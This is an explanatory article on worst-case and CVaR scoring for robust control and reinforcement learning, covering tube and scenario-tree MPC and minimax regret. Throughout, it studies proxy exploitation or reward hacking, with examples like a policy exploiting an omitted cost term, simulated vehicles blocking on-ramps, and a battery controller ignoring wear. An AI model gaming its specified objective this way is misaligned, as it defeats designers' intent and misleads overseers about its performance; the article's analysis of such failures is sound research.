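# Worst-case and tail-risk scoring as a baseline for learned control policies, and whether it resists proxy exploitation

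## What are worst-case and tail-risk scores, and what is proxy exploitation?

Worst-case and tail-risk scores rate a plan whose outcome is uncertain. A worst-case score is the plan's highest cost over a set of possible futures. A tail-risk score is usually the average cost over some worst fraction of those futures, such as the worst fifth or hundredth. Control engineers use both scores to design robust controllers, which researchers use as baselines for controllers trained by machine learning. Some researchers also propose the scores as a defence against a different problem, proxy exploitation, in which a controller does very well on the cost its designers specified but badly at what they wanted.

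### Policies, costs and scenarios

A policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. In a hotel, the observation might be the room temperature and the weather, and the action might be a setting for the chilled-water valve. Control engineers mostly say "controller" and machine-learning researchers mostly say "policy", but *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats the words as synonyms.

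The sign convention matters more, because bad outcomes are at the top of a list of costs but at the bottom of a list of rewards. Control theory looks for the policy that minimizes the total cost over all steps, while reinforcement learning looks for the one that maximizes the total reward. The two problems are the same because each step's reward is minus its cost (r = −c). *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary that matches the two fields' terms, such as "agent" for "controller" and "reward" for the opposite of "cost".

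Model predictive control (MPC) computes its actions while the system runs. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict where short sequences of actions would lead from the current state, picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, applies only the first action, and then plans again from the state the system actually reaches. Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computation beforehand. A policy, often a neural network, acts in a simulator or in the real system, and an algorithm adjusts it over many trials to increase its reward. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and a convenient model exists, and RL where they can generate large amounts of training data.

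Control theorists commonly write the next state as f(s, a) + η, where s is the present state, a is the action and η is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A scenario is one possible realisation of the disturbances over the planning horizon and of any unknown parameters of f. A nominal controller plans with one best-guess model and ignores the uncertainty. A robust controller plans for many scenarios at once, so its designer needs a rule for combining their costs into one number.

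### Four scores for two policies

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, call any such rule a risk metric, meaning a function ρ that takes an uncertain cost Z and returns a single number. They compare it to the deposit that a licensing agency might require to cover whatever a robot could break. The size of the deposit is ρ(Z), and different metrics correspond to more or less cautious agencies.

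Across ten equally likely scenarios, policy A has a cost of 1 in nine and 20 in the tenth, while policy B has a cost of 4 in all ten.

The mean is 2.9 for A and 4 for B, so an agency that cares only about averages prefers A. The worst-case score is 20 for A and 4 for B, so an agency that cares only about the worst case prefers B. Worst-case scoring is known to favor overly cautious policies. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of an autonomous car that never leaves the garage because its only aim is never to crash.

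Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that the policy exceeds with at most a chosen small probability α, so VaR_α(Z) is the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α. With α at 20%, policy A has a VaR of 1, because its cost goes above 1 in only one scenario out of ten. Policy B has a VaR of 4. A therefore scores better, and it would still score better if the tenth scenario cost ten billion instead of 20. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a controller with a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion gets a better VaR at the 30% level than a controller whose cost never exceeds 3.

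Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which people in finance call expected shortfall, repairs this by averaging over the whole bad tail:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With ten scenarios and α = 0.2, it averages the two worst. Their costs are 20 and 1 for A, so its CVaR is 10.5, and 4 and 4 for B, so its CVaR is 4. B therefore scores better at this level.

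CVaR equals the mean at α = 100% and rises to the worst case as α shrinks, which is why *RAP* (2022), a paper on planning for robots, describes such measures as lying between the expected and the highest cost. For policy A, CVaR is 1 + 1.9/α when α is at least 10%. It equals B's score of 4 at an α of about 63%, so anyone who averages over less than the worst 63% of outcomes will prefer B. Some authors define α the opposite way. In *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022), an α near 1 means extreme caution and the tail has size 1 − α, so the worst 20% corresponds to α = 0.8.

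The review *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) points out another defect of VaR, which is that it is not subadditive, meaning that the score of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate scores. For example, if two machines each have an independent 4% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 100, each has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. CVaR is subadditive, and in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

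### A policy that wins on every score

Now add policy C. Its measured cost is 0.5 in every scenario. It gets there by exploiting a term that the designers left out of the cost function, and with the missing term put back its cost is 12 in every scenario. (Suppose that A and B do not touch the missing term, so that their measured and true costs agree.)

| Score | A | B | C, measured | C, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
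| Mean | 2.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 |
| VaR, 20% level | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Worst case | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 |

All four scores rank C first on measured cost, whatever the value of α, because they are monotonic. This means that if one cost is no higher than another in every outcome, its score is no higher either. Monotonicity is the first property that Majumdar and Pavone require of a sensible risk metric. With all four scores, adding a constant to every cost also adds the same constant to the score. C's measured cost is at least 0.5 below its rivals' in each of the ten scenarios, so the two properties together guarantee that its score is at least 0.5 below theirs.

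Giving up monotonicity would be a poor solution. Mean plus variance, a popular score in robotics, is not monotonic, and Majumdar and Pavone show that it can give a better score to a controller that does worse in one outcome and no better in any other. It also would not help here, because C's measured cost has no variance.

In the last column, B beats C by true cost on every row, as it should, but the worst-case score still ranks C ahead of A, 12 against 20. So a robust score is not a test for exploitation even when it uses the right cost function, because it ranks outcomes by how bad they are, regardless of the cause. The proposed defence depends on whether a score designed against bad luck can still protect against a badly written objective.

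### Proxy exploitation

The true objective is what the designers want, which they may be unable to measure. The proxy is the measurable cost or reward that stands in for it. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), people usually write proxies by hand or use an algorithm to infer them from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. Proxy exploitation is improving the proxy at the expense of the true objective. The RL literature calls this reward hacking, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it to the older literature on Goodhart's law, which describes how pursuing a measure diverges from pursuing the goal behind it.

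A small example is the reward that Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed in *From Data to Valves* for a learned controller of hotel air-conditioning valves. The reward had one term for comfort and one for energy. The controller could have earned a bonus for using less energy than a target by keeping a valve closed, even as comfort collapsed, so they set the bonus to zero. This was a design precaution rather than a response to a reported failure on a live system, as the controller had run only in simulation and in a shadow mode that logs its advice without acting on it.

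*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes deciding whether a true outcome is bad enough to count as exploitation by comparing it with the outcome of a reference policy, some known and acceptable way of behaving. In its traffic example, autonomous vehicles are rewarded for average speed on a motorway. They learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps is stopped. By the true objective, this is worse than ordinary human driving. If B is the reference, policy C also fails this test, at 12 against 4.

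*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of proxy exploitation and showed that a narrower objective, with the difficult terms left out, can usually be exploited. Training on such a proxy does not always lead to exploitation, though. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that even if a proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, the policy that training produces may be good or bad.

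*Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) simulated a 20-megawatt battery that bought and sold power at New England's 2015 prices, under three sets of market rules. A controller that put no price on the wear from charging and discharging had both the highest revenue and the largest loss under all three. In the market with five-minute settlement, it earned $789,300 over the year but used up about $2.9 million worth of battery cells, for a net loss of $2.1 million. At that rate, the battery would last 1.1 years. A controller with a detailed price on wear earned less than half the revenue but made a profit of $276,300, and its battery would last eight years.

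The simulation gave the controller perfectly accurate price forecasts, so it contained no bad luck for a worst-case or tail-risk score to guard against. The controller that ignored wear would have done extremely well on any score based only on revenue. The improvement came from changing the objective.

### Three things that may be uncertain

Computing a worst case requires choosing an uncertainty set, the set of possibilities to consider. These can be different disturbances (such as the weather or the price of power), different models of the system (such as how fast a room loses heat or a battery ages), or different objectives. A controller may be called "robust" to any of these, but robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to another.

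Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2025) list an unknown cost and unknown dynamics as separate challenges in *A view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions*. Their scenarios, each a version of the system model under some uncertainty, cover model errors and outside disturbances. For the unknown cost, they instead train on a simple signal of whether the system has reached its goal.

Battery research also shows that a controller can have a perfect model and still optimise the wrong objective. The usual fix for the missing wear term, recommended by the review *Advances in Battery Energy Storage Management* (2026), is to include the cost of degradation in the objective, so that the battery runs only when revenue exceeds that cost. In *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024) tested this fix with a controller that knew exactly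 how the battery would age. They simplified the ageing model so that the controller and the simulated battery used the same one, charged for wear at a rate based on the purchase price, and then varied the rate. The most profitable rate was about six times the one based on the purchase price with no discounting of future income, and about three times at 5% interest. The purchase price is a poor guide to how much future revenue is lost to wear. They report that where the two differ, profit can fall 30–50% short of the best case. A better ageing model could not have closed that gap, because the controller's model was already exact.

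CVaR also guards against errors in the scenario probabilities. It equals the highest mean cost that reweighting the scenarios can produce, provided that no scenario's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. With ten equally likely scenarios and α at 20%, a scenario's probability can rise from 10% to at most 50%. Putting 50% on policy A's bad scenario and the rest on its ordinary ones gives 10.5 again. But reweighting leaves the measured costs unchanged, so policy C, whose measured costs are all 0.5, still scores 0.5.

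Worst-case scoring can penalize C only if the uncertainty set includes other objectives. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this by training a policy against an adversary that picks the true reward from among all those that correlate with the proxy to a given degree. In the small example, adding one alternative cost function with the missing term would raise C's worst case to 12, and B would win. The difficulty is that somebody has to make the set wide enough to include a term that the designers forgot.

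### Yardstick or objective

A score can serve as a yardstick for comparing finished policies, or as the objective on which an algorithm optimises a policy.

CVaR is a common evaluation metric. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) evaluated policies for a simulated HIV treatment by running each for 500 test episodes and averaging the total reward of the worst ten, which gives CVaR at the 2% level. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) similarly computes CVaR over repeated runs of trained network-defence agents. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applies CVaR to repeated runs of one fixed policy to measure how badly it can do, to the final results of many training runs to measure how badly training can turn out, and to the changes in performance between consecutive checkpoints to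 measure how far performance can drop during training. A reported CVaR therefore means little unless the reader knows which results it was computed from. The same paper found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

In *RAP*, a robot minimises CVaR when it plans. The adversarial training against correlated rewards likewise optimises its worst-case score.

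Proxy exploitation affects the two roles quite differently. Someone who uses a score as a yardstick applies it to existing policies. If none of them resembles C, the comparison between A and B is sound despite the missing term. An optimiser searches every policy it can represent for the lowest score. C has the lowest score, so a sufficiently thorough search ends there. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this for a simplified setting in which the proxy increases with some of the attributes people care about and omits the rest. In that setting, if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

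The roles overlap in practice. A team that trains three hundred policies and keeps the one with the best CVaR is optimising CVaR, though slowly. An evaluation score also fails to catch exploitation if it uses the same measured cost as training, since C's tail looks as good as its average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises practitioners to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the battery, this would have meant recording the state of the cells alongside the revenue.

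## How does robust MPC plan for the worst case, and what does the caution cost?

Robust and nominal model predictive controllers solve different problems at each step. Diehl, in *Robust Dynamic Optimization*, illustrates the difference with a car taking a corner. A nominal controller plans a path that cuts the corner tightly. Some of the positions the car could reach under different disturbances overlap the corner, so the car would often crash. A robust plan keeps the middle of the set of reachable positions some distance away from the corner. Engineers call this distance a backoff. It's the simplest example of the drawback of caution, because the car takes a longer path on every lap, even when nothing goes wrong.

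### The min-max problem

A nominal controller replans from the measured state at every step, so it corrects some of its own errors. *Fusion of Machine Learning and MPC under Uncertainty* (Mesbah, Wabersich and colleagues) notes that this correction may not be enough when disturbances or model errors are large.

The robust version takes the worst case inside the optimisation:

minimise over a₀, …, a_{H−1} the maximum over η₀, …, η_{H−1} ∈ W of ℓ(s₀, a₀) + … + ℓ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + V(s_H)

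subject to the following, for every disturbance sequence in W:

- s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k) + η_k
- s_k ∈ S and a_k ∈ A
- s_H ∈ S_f

Here H is the planning horizon, ℓ is the cost of one step, V is a final cost that stands in for costs after the horizon, W is the set of possible disturbances, and S and A are the allowed states and actions. S_f is a set of final states from which the controller can keep meeting the constraints. Gros (2025) writes the problem in essentially this form in *RL and MPC*, noting that classical stability proofs need the maximum in the cost and that the final set ensures that a problem solvable now will still be solvable at the next step.

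One control step goes like this:

1. The controller measures the current state s₀.
2. For a candidate list of actions, it finds the disturbance sequence that gives the highest total cost, and checks that no sequence breaks a constraint.
3. It searches over candidates for the list whose highest cost is lowest.
4. It applies only a₀, waits for the real disturbance to happen, and starts again from the new state.

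W usually contains infinitely many disturbances, so the second item can't be handled by checking every one. But if the model is linear, the costs and constraints are convex and W is a box, the worst case always lies at a corner of the box. With one disturbance that has two extremes and a horizon of 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences to check.

The worst-case guarantee is that the constraints hold if W is right, and somebody has to choose W. Gros requires the real next state to lie in f(s, a) + W with probability one. A designer can check that every prediction error in the recorded data falls inside W, but Gros adds that no amount of data can establish that future errors will too.

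### Why a fixed plan is too cautious

Suppose s is a hotel room's temperature minus its set temperature, in degrees. In hour k, the controller changes the temperature by a_k, up to 2 degrees in either direction, and the weather changes it by η_k, up to 1 degree in either direction. So s_{k+1} = s_k + a_k + η_k. The room starts at s = 0 and must stay within 2 degrees of the set temperature.

The min-max problem above has no solution for this room once the horizon reaches three hours. The temperature after three hours is the sum of the three planned actions and three disturbances, and the disturbances can add up to anything from −3 to 3. The possible temperatures therefore span 6 degrees, but the allowed band is only 4 degrees wide, so no choice of three fixed actions can guarantee that the temperature stays inside it.

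Yet the simple rule a = −s keeps the room within 1 degree forever by cancelling the weather's effect from the previous hour. The fixed plan fails because it sets the third hour's action now, without using the temperature readings that will arrive before then.

Control theorists call such a plan open-loop. *Decentralized Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Power System Oscillation Damping* (2019) describes the same mismatch, in which the controller receives new measurements and re-solves its problem, but the optimisation does not account for this. Reiter and colleagues call the resulting predictions unrealistically conservative, and according to *Feedback min-max model predictive control*, open-loop formulations often severely underestimate what is feasible.

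The fix is to plan over functions μ₀, …, μ_{H−1} instead of fixed actions. Each function maps the state at its time step to an action, and the controller chooses the functions that minimise the worst-case cost. Scokaert and Mayne (1998), in *Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems*, discussed an early form of this and reported better performance than standard MPC. But a function can assign any action to any state, so the controller has infinitely many values to choose, and standard solvers can't search over them.

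Researchers therefore restrict the search to a family of simple rules. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, describes building each rule from a set of functions chosen in advance, so that the solver only has to find their weights. A common family makes each action depend linearly on the disturbances so far:

a_k = v_k + L_{k,0} η₀ + … + L_{k,k−1} η_{k−1}

In the hotel room, setting every v to 0 and reacting only to the latest disturbance, with a coefficient of −1, reproduces the rule that worked. Reiter and colleagues explain that this form is appealing because it leads to a convex problem for linear systems, whereas searching directly for the best reaction to the state is highly nonconvex. However, disturbance feedback increases the size of a ten-hour plan from ten numbers to 55.

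*Once upon a time step* (2023) also attributes much of the conservatism to requiring predicted open-loop paths to satisfy the constraints under every disturbance along the horizon. It proposes guaranteeing that the closed loop satisfies the constraints without imposing them on the predicted paths.

### Tube MPC

Tube MPC settles the feedback rule before the system runs. It splits the state into a nominal part z, which follows the model as though there were no disturbances, and an error e = s − z. The action is split the same way, into a planned part v and a correction K(s − z), where K is a fixed gain. For a linear model with next state As + Ba + η, the error then follows

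e_{k+1} = (A + BK) e_k + η_k

and the plan has dropped out of the equation. If K makes the error shrink, there is a bounded set Z that the error never leaves once it is inside. That set, drawn around the nominal path, is the tube.

The controller then plans the nominal path with tighter constraints. The state constraints shrink by the size of the tube, and the action constraints shrink by the largest correction that K could apply. *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) states that if the real state starts in the tube and the nominal path meets the tightened constraints, every possible real path is guaranteed to meet the original ones.

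In the hotel room, with a gain of K = −1, the error equals the latest disturbance, so the tube extends 1 degree either way. The nominal temperature has to stay within 1 degree instead of 2, and the planned action within 1 instead of 2, because the controller reserves the rest for disturbances. With a weaker gain of K = −0.5, half of each error remains after an hour, so errors can build up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 degrees. The tube then fills the whole allowed band, and the nominal temperature has to stay at exactly zero.

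For larger systems, nobody can add up infinitely many sets. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) shows that if the sum stops after m terms, a margin of rγᵐ/(1 − γ) covers the remaining terms, where r is the size of the largest disturbance and γ < 1 is the factor by which the error shrinks at each step. In the weak-gain example, the first three terms add up to 1.75 degrees and the margin is 0.25, which gives the full 2 degrees.

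Tube MPC is practical because nearly all the extra computation happens beforehand. In *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026), engineers compute the tube and the tightened constraints once, on the ground, and the spacecraft then solves a problem similar to the nominal one at each step. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) formulates the full min-max problem over policies, then offers a tube as the practical alternative, as most of this literature does.

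A tube of constant size is wider than necessary near the start of the plan, because errors have not had time to build up. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), which balances a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, uses a tube that widens along the horizon by the recursion δ_{i+1} = 0.815 δ_i + δ₁. By the last of its 20 steps, the tube is about 5.3 times as wide as at the first. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) uses a tube that widens during aggressive manoeuvres and tends to narrow afterwards. Because of this caution, the later part of the car's plan keeps a distance from the edge of the track and leaves some of the car's acceleration unused.

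The fixed gain can also make tube MPC more conservative. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) describes basic tube MPC as a special case of disturbance feedback in which the designer fixes the gains in advance. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) optimises the feedback instead, and its method was less conservative than standard tube methods in the paper's experiments.

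Robust tube controllers commonly ensure that the constraints hold in the worst case but minimise the cost of the nominal path. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* sets up its problem this way. Such a controller doesn't minimise the worst-case score of its plan. If its designers left a term out of the cost and wrote no constraint to cover it, the controller can exploit the gap as easily as a nominal one can, except where the tighter limits happen to prevent it.

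### Scenario trees

Multi-stage MPC replaces the continuous set W with a short list of possible outcomes and plans a separate response to each. The plan is a tree whose root is the present state. Each branch is one outcome of the uncertain quantities over the next step, and a scenario is a complete path from root to leaf.

Each planned action can depend only on information available when the controller takes it. Scenarios that pass through the same point of the tree can't yet be told apart, so they must share the same action there. Once they branch, their actions may differ. This rule, called non-anticipativity, lets later actions in the plan depend on future thermometer readings. It also means that the plan has a single first action, which the controller applies.

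A scenario tree grows quickly as it branches at more decisions. Suppose a hotel room has two uncertain parameters, how fast it loses heat and how strongly the valve acts, and the designer considers a low, a middle and a high value of each. That makes 9 combinations, so a tree that branches at each of five decisions has 9⁵ = 59,049 scenarios. Designers therefore let the tree branch only during the first few decisions, called the robust horizon, and assume that the parameters stay constant along each path afterwards. With a robust horizon of 2, the tree has 9² = 81 scenarios. A five-decision plan then has 1 first action, 9 second actions and 81 actions at each of the remaining three decisions, or 253 in all, compared with 5 in a nominal plan. Gros notes that shallow trees are common because of this growth.

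Orrico, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *MPC strategies for density profile control with pellet fueling*, used a scenario tree to control fueling in a simulation of ITER, the international fusion reactor. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller decides whether to inject a frozen fuel pellet into the plasma. It has to keep the core density close to a target without ever letting the density near the edge exceed a limit, because exceeding it would cause a plasma disruption that could damage the reactor, perhaps irreparably. Each pellet leaves its fuel in a slightly different place, and the model's prediction error was an order of magnitude higher just after a pellet than when none had been fired.

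They rejected open-loop min-max planning as overly conservative. Tube-based MPC wouldn't work either, because it holds part of the control action in reserve, and a decision to fire or not fire can't be split. They used a scenario tree instead, with a robust horizon of 1, meaning that it branched only at the first step. The model had four uncertain parameters, whose extremes would have given 16 combinations, but the parameters were correlated in the data, so a statistical analysis reduced these to 4 representative cases.

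| Controller | Mean tracking error | Breaches of the density limit | Longest time to compute an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.549% | 4 | 4.346 s |
| Scenario tree, exact | 0.569% | 0 | 80.54 s |
| Scenario tree, approximate | 0.582% | 0 | 0.121 s |

In the 10-second simulation, the nominal controller's breaches came in two pairs, each lasting two consecutive milliseconds. At the first breach, the nominal model had predicted a density just under the limit, while three of the four scenarios predicted that the pellet would push the density over the limit. Either tree controller would have held that pellet back.

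Caution raised the tracking error, the quantity being controlled, by only 4–6%, and that error was already small. The bigger drawback was computing time. The exact version needed up to 80 seconds for a decision due in a tenth of a second. The approximate version, which first allows fractional pellets and then penalises them until every value is 0 or 1, came close to the deadline, and its average of 0.065 seconds was within it.

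The test also favoured the method, because the simulated plasma was itself a simplified linear model and its random pellet behaviour came from the same data as the four scenarios. Orrico and colleagues say that the method still has to be validated on a high-fidelity plasma simulator. As with the tubes, their problem averages the objective over the scenarios and enforces only the density limit in every one.

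### Which branches matter

A scenario tree is useful only if its scenarios would change the decision. The similarity of two price paths doesn't determine whether they call for the same action or opposite ones. The usual way to shrink a large set of sampled futures, which is to keep the few that best match the overall distribution, may therefore not keep the ones that matter to the decision.

In *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning*, Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to build the tree, using the controller's profit as the reward. The controller bought and sold power with a battery under simulated prices. At each step, the network assigned each of a set of sampled price paths to one of six leaves, and an ordinary solver then found the best plan for the resulting tree. The solver's objective combined the mean cost with CVaR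 terms.

The network used only 1.7 to 2.4 of its six leaves on average. It usually built something close to a single forecast and branched only occasionally. With ten sampled paths, it earned a mean profit of 1,434, compared with 1,315 for the best standard reduction method and 1,235 for a controller that planned on the average forecast. With 300 paths, their mean profits were nearly equal, at 1,638, 1,644 and 1,615 respectively.

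The controllers differed more in their bad outcomes than in their averages. In the ten-path case, the mean profit over the worst tenth of the test series was 524 for the learned trees and 278 for the average forecast. The average-forecast controller lost 317 on its worst series, while the learned trees made a profit on every series. Some of this advantage came from branching itself, since trees that assigned the paths to leaves at random also beat the average forecast in the worst tenth, at every sample size.

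Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2026), in *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints*, explain why so few branches can suffice. Each point in a tree makes a group of histories share one decision, and they define the point's regret as the expected extra cost of sharing. They prove that the total loss from using the tree is exactly the sum of these regrets, each weighted by its probability, if the uncertainty affects only the costs and not the constraints. A tree should therefore branch where sharing a decision would add a lot of cost. In their battery problem, wear and conversion losses make it unprofitable to trade on small price differences. Two of their three ways of estimating the regrets produced a tree with one dominant branch for holding the battery still and small branches for the extreme prices at which it pays to charge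 or discharge.

Both results assume a good forecast. Pavirani and colleagues tested a linear problem and gave the controller samples from the true price process. They describe this as the most favourable setting for the methods they compared against. Bruneel and colleagues warn that a bigger tree doesn't correct a wrong probability model. With historical Belgian prices, one set of their trees had a lower predicted cost than a standard method but didn't reliably earn more.

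The training signal also affects which branches a network keeps. Pavirani and colleagues used a profit measure that omits the cost of battery wear, the same term missing from the New England simulation. A network trained on it learns to keep branches that matter for trading revenue, but isn't rewarded for keeping those that matter only for battery life. Bruneel and colleagues include a cycling cost of 125 euros per megawatt-hour, which helps determine where their trees branch.

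### How many scenarios are enough?

The tokamak study used a statistical analysis to pick a few extreme scenarios from its data. A different method draws them at random and counts how many are needed for a guarantee. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and colleagues developed it in the 2000s under the name of the scenario approach. The planner draws N scenarios and finds the best plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the problem is convex and has d decision variables, it is enough to take

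N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With that many samples, the chance that the plan breaks a constraint in a new scenario is at most ε. This bound can fail if the samples happen to be too mild, but the probability of that is at most β.

For example, take ε = 0.05, β = one in a million, and a plan with d = 10 numbers in it. Then 40 × (ln(1,000,000) + 10) ≈ 952.6, so N has to be at least 953. Lowering β to one in a billion raises N only to 1,229, while halving ε from its original value doubles N to 1,906. Replacing the ten fixed actions with the disturbance-feedback rule, which has 55 numbers, makes the plan less cautious than an open-loop one but raises N from 953 to 2,753.

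The number of uncertain quantities doesn't appear in the formula because, in a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the best plan. Removing any of the others would leave the plan unchanged. This argument fails for problems with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fire a pellet.

The guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution, but it assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution as the future scenarios. Weather records from three mild summers are not a reliable basis for planning for a heatwave. The distribution also has to stay the same whatever the plan does. A large battery whose trades move the price breaks that assumption, because carrying out a plan that looked safe at the sampled prices changes the prices. The formula also limits only how often a constraint fails, not how badly, so the remaining 5% could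 include anything from a slightly warm room to a fire.

### When caution stops everything

The standard name for the main objection comes from the title of Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper, *The Price of Robustness*. It refers to how much worse the best robust plan performs than the best nominal plan when the nominal model is right. This loss was small in the tokamak, but in other systems a robust plan can give up everything the system was built to do.

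Suppose a battery can trade at any level x from 0 (idle) to 1 (full power), and its profit is x times a margin that could lie anywhere from −20 to 100. The worst-case profit is −20x, so the best level by worst-case score is x = 0. It stays there if the top of the range rises from 100 to a million, or if the bottom rises from −20 to −1. But if the designer can rule out every margin below 1, the best level jumps to full power. Whether the battery trades depends on the lower end of the range, which is often the part that designers know least about.

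Inaction wins here because idling has a certain profit of zero, while every other choice can lose something. The same holds when the set contains different cost functions instead of different prices. Inaction doesn't win in every system, since a closed valve on a hot day violates the comfort limit and a car that stops on a motorway is in danger. It is attractive when the cost function doesn't penalize it, which is sometimes a design mistake. If an autonomous car's cost function counts crashes but has no term for failing to arrive, then staying in the garage is proxy exploitation, and worst-case scoring makes it more likely.

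Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied a case in which the robot does have somewhere to go. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each pedestrian might walk. As the crowd gets denser, the predicted positions cover every route, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause argue that sharper predictions alone wouldn't fix this, because in a dense crowd even perfect predictions of people walking independently can leave no gap. Their solution was to model the pedestrians and the robot together, so that the plan could include the gaps that open when people make room for one another and for a robot.

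### Smaller sets, recourse and regret

Sometimes the uncertainty set is too big. Bertsimas and Sim observed that a box-shaped set protects against every quantity reaching its worst value at once, which is usually very unlikely. They replaced it with a budget Γ, the number of quantities that may be at their worst together.

Suppose a hotel's cooling plant serves 100 rooms, and each room may need up to 0.5 kilowatts more than expected. Full protection requires 50 kilowatts of spare capacity. If the designer assumes that at most 25 rooms reach their maximum together, 12.5 kilowatts are enough. Bertsimas and Sim show that if the deviations are independent and symmetric, the probability of a shortfall is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain quantities and Γ is the number assumed to reach their maximum together. With Γ = 25 and n = 100, the bound is 4.4%, so a quarter of the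 full reserve is enough in at least 95% of cases. The bound no longer applies on the hottest day of the year, because all 100 rooms need more cooling at once and the deviations are not independent.

Recourse, the freedom to react later, is a better answer where it is available, because it leaves the uncertainty set unchanged. The hotel room problem had no solution until the plan included future thermometer readings, which made it easy to solve. But recourse isn't enough to make the battery controller trade. If the controller can stop trading after an hour, its worst loss might shrink from 20 to 5, but idling still has a better worst case of zero. A milder score such as CVaR can help there, because one unlikely loss no longer determines the ranking by itself.

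Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, instead picks the action whose highest regret across scenarios is lowest. An action's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result that any available action could have achieved in that scenario. The table shows made-up profits, in euros, for a battery operator who must decide whether to charge before knowing if the price will rise or fall.

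| Action | Profit if price rises | Profit if price falls | Worst profit | Regret if price rises | Regret if price falls | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Charge at half power | 50 | −10 | −10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Charge at full power | 100 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The worst-case score picks idling. Minimax regret picks full power, because it counts a missed gain of 100 as a loss of 100. No probabilities are involved in either choice. (The regret that Bruneel and colleagues use to build trees is an average over histories, so it does need probabilities.)

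One weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose the operator could also sell stored energy now and buy it back later, losing 150 if the price rises and gaining 95 if it falls. The best result under a falling price is now 95, and the highest regret is 100 for idling, 105 for half power, 115 for full power and 250 for selling. Idling now wins, even though selling has by far the highest regret of the four. The worst-case score doesn't have this problem, since it rates each action by its own results.

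Regret also does not help when the objective is badly written. Policy C exploited a missing cost term and had the lowest measured cost of the three policies in all ten scenarios, so its regret is zero in each.

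## How is tail risk computed and optimised over scenarios?

To compute the CVaR of a finished plan, the planner sorts the scenario costs and averages the worst fraction α. Minimising CVaR is harder, because changing the plan changes which scenarios are the worst. With 200 scenarios and α at 5%, the tail could be any of about 2 × 10¹⁶ groups of ten.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that the planner doesn't have to search through these groups:

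CVaR_α(Z) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(Z − η)₊] }

Here η is a trial threshold, and (Z − η)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. For policy A, which costs 1 in nine scenarios and 20 in the tenth, the formula gives these values at α = 20%:

| Threshold η | Average excess over η | η + 5 × average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
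| 10 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

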